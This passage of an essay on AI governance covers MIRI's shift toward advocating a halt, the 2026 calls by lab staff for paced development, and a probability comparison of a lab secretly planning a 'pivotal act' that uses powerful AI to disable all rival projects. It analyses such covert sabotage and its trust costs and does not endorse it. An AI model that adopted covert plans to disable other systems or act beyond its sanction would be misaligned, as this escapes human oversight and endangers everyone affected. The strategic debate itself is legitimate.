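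Fortune (2026) reports that export controls then took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. An administration that disliked regulation had responded to a warning by restricting access to finished models, but that is much easier than stopping companies from training stronger ones.

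### How MIRI came to advocate a halt

In 2017 MIRI still thought that a single careful project was the most likely way to end the acute risk period. Six years later, in the *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large computer clusters that train AI and to set a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. There would be no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would track every GPU sold and immediately make agreements to stop the work from moving abroad.

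MIRI adopted a similar goal for the whole institute. Its January 2024 strategy update gave two main reasons. MIRI thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent extinction, and it had noticed that policymakers were more willing to discuss the danger after ChatGPT's release.

Both reasons support premise 5. The usual pivotal act requires an extremely powerful AI that does what its makers intend, so an institute that loses hope in alignment should also lose hope in the act. The cooperative route had also become a little more promising. But neither reason depends on lost trust. MIRI could change its strategy without agreeing with Critch that planning a pivotal act does harm. Its example shows only that people who take the case for pivotal acts very seriously can come to prefer a treaty.

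The halt would still rely on force. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium, and should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. When critics accused him of calling for violence, he replied that he hadn't proposed using nuclear weapons first. He also thought the enforcing states should say explicitly what they would do, so that a country such as Russia wouldn't wrongly expect them to back down.

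An airstrike would damage the data centre at least as badly as a lab's sabotage, but governments would announce the threat in advance, and a country could avoid the strike by complying. A lab planning a pivotal act has every reason to hide the plan from its targets. Countries that signed the agreement would therefore have less reason to feel betrayed by an airstrike than by a lab's attack, though a country that had refused to sign might find the airstrike just as frightening.

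### What cooperation in 2026 relied on

The labs took some steps towards a pivotal process in 2026. In June, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web reported that it had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The number soon passed 1,200.

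The letter's signatories said the world lacked the tools to control the pace of automated AI development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi strongly endorsed the letter and would have gone somewhat further. The signatories gave up nothing by signing, so the letter is only weak evidence that their employers would accept a real limit. But it shows that people at competing labs could agree on a request, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

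The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". But by asking for a way to slow down together, they suggested that they would slow down if their rivals did. That is closer to a trust dilemma than to the prisoner's dilemma Axios describes. A leaked plan to disable rivals could therefore do a lot of harm, whereas in a strict prisoner's dilemma there would be no voluntary restraint for it to undermine.

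How much a lab's pace depends on its competitors may vary from lab to lab. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, which gives some companies a strong reason to race regardless of what their competitors do. Labs have also slowed down alone for short periods. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, and Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in November.

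AI labs already faced plenty of distrust. In early September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A leaked pivotal-act plan would give critics like Bores a much stronger example of a lab saying one thing and preparing to do another.

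On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that labs admit outside evaluators to work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators work inside a lab, so they have a better chance than any outsider of noticing that it is preparing an attack. Their presence might reassure rivals who fear a pivotal act, and would make a secret plan harder to keep. But the lab has to show them sensitive work and trust them not to pass it on. If a lab with embedded evaluators turned out to have a plan for sabotage, its rivals would want to know whether the evaluators had missed it or kept quiet. They might then refuse to admit anyone from the evaluators' organisation.

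The White House Accord depends even more on good faith. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would risk only its reputation. But the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so people who want a slowdown would lose little if it collapsed.

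Officials had meanwhile refused to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI. Trump vowed never to "stifle" the technology.

Bessent was describing what a state does in a trust dilemma when its trust is too low. But he expressed distrust of China, not of AI labs or safety campaigners. Even if every safety-minded actor had a perfect reputation, someone would still have to change his mind about China. Exposing a pivotal-act plan might therefore remove only part of an already small chance of cooperation. The chance wasn't zero, since the same administration agreed to a dialogue with China on AI later that month.

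### A comparison limited to trust

Some simple arithmetic shows when the cooperative route is worth protecting. Let c be the chance that cooperation ends the acute risk period if nobody attempts a pivotal act. Let c′ be the chance that it does so after an attempt has failed and outsiders know who was responsible. Let p be the chance that the act works. A lab that leaves cooperation alone can expect success with probability c. If it attempts the act, the probability of success is p + (1 − p)c′, because cooperation may still rescue the world after a failure. The attempt is better only if:

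p > (c − c′) / (1 − c′)

The figures here are illustrations, not estimates:

| Chance of cooperation without an attempt (c) | Chance after an exposed failure (c′) | The act must be likelier to work than |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 33% |
| 3% | 0% | 3% |

In the bottom row, a failed attempt ruins cooperation completely, but this hardly counts against the attempt because there was so little to ruin. Someone as pessimistic about pivotal processes as Bensinger could accept everything Critch says about trust and still think a lab should act. Arguments about trust won't change that person's mind without evidence that cooperation could work or that the act probably wouldn't.

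Secrecy matters most when cooperation is promising. If cooperation has a 40% chance of succeeding and the act has a 50% chance of working, an attempt gives a 55% chance of a good outcome, compared with 40% for leaving cooperation alone. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the plan is exposed before the lab can act, and that exposure stops the attempt and lowers the chance of cooperation to 10%. The attempt then gives only a 32.5% chance of a good outcome. It is worse than leaving cooperation alone whenever the chance of early exposure is above one in three. But if cooperation had only a 3% chance at the start, the attempt would still be far better at the same 50% risk of exposure, with a 25% chance of a good outcome compared with 3%.

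A careful lab might prefer to keep a plan in reserve, attacking only if cooperation had clearly failed. If it could recognise that failure in time, it would succeed with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7, provided that the plan stayed secret. This is a better argument for planning than any argument for attacking at once. But it depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose that each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the plan in any year. Multiplying together everyone's chances of keeping quiet, which is more accurate than Grimes's formula, gives these results for five years of waiting:

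| People who know | Chance of exposure | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because there is no plan | – | 0.40 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.67 |
| 500 | 92% | 0.15 |

The result for ten people is too high, because ten executives with only a written plan are not ready to disable every AI project in the world. If their plan had only a 5% chance of working, the overall figure would be about 0.41, which is hardly better than having no plan. The calculation also includes only one lab's risk of a leak. If five labs each kept such a plan, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%, and one leak could damage cooperation for all five.

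The comparison leaves out the direct damage from a failed act. An AI powerful enough to stop every rival could kill everyone if it didn't do what its makers intended, and an attack on Chinese data centres could start a war. If every failed act ended the world, the bar in the more hopeful case would rise from 33% to 40%. The rise is small because the formula counts only whether humanity eventually escapes the danger, so a war that killed millions wouldn't change the result as long as humanity survived.

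Researchers at the labs give little reason to think that p is high. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that the company didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He also takes seriously the danger that a pivotal act is meant to prevent, and puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. A lab that hasn't solved alignment would have poor grounds for giving its act a 50% chance of success.

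The lab that acts is also likely to have overestimated its chances. If several labs could attempt a pivotal act and each made an honest guess at p, the most optimistic would try first. Its partners and competitors might have had good reasons for a lower guess, but that lab couldn't ask them without revealing the plan.

There may also be options that involve neither a treaty nor an attack. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suggested that a leading lab with a safe AGI could use it to defend people, for example by producing vaccines against engineered viruses. It could also announce that it would shut down any AI actively trying to harm many people, which breaks far fewer norms than shutting down every project in advance. The commenter conceded that a project slowed by its own caution might fall behind less careful ones. A lab trying this would need governments and customers to let it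 grow, and they would be less willing if they had already read its memo proposing to disable all other AI projects.
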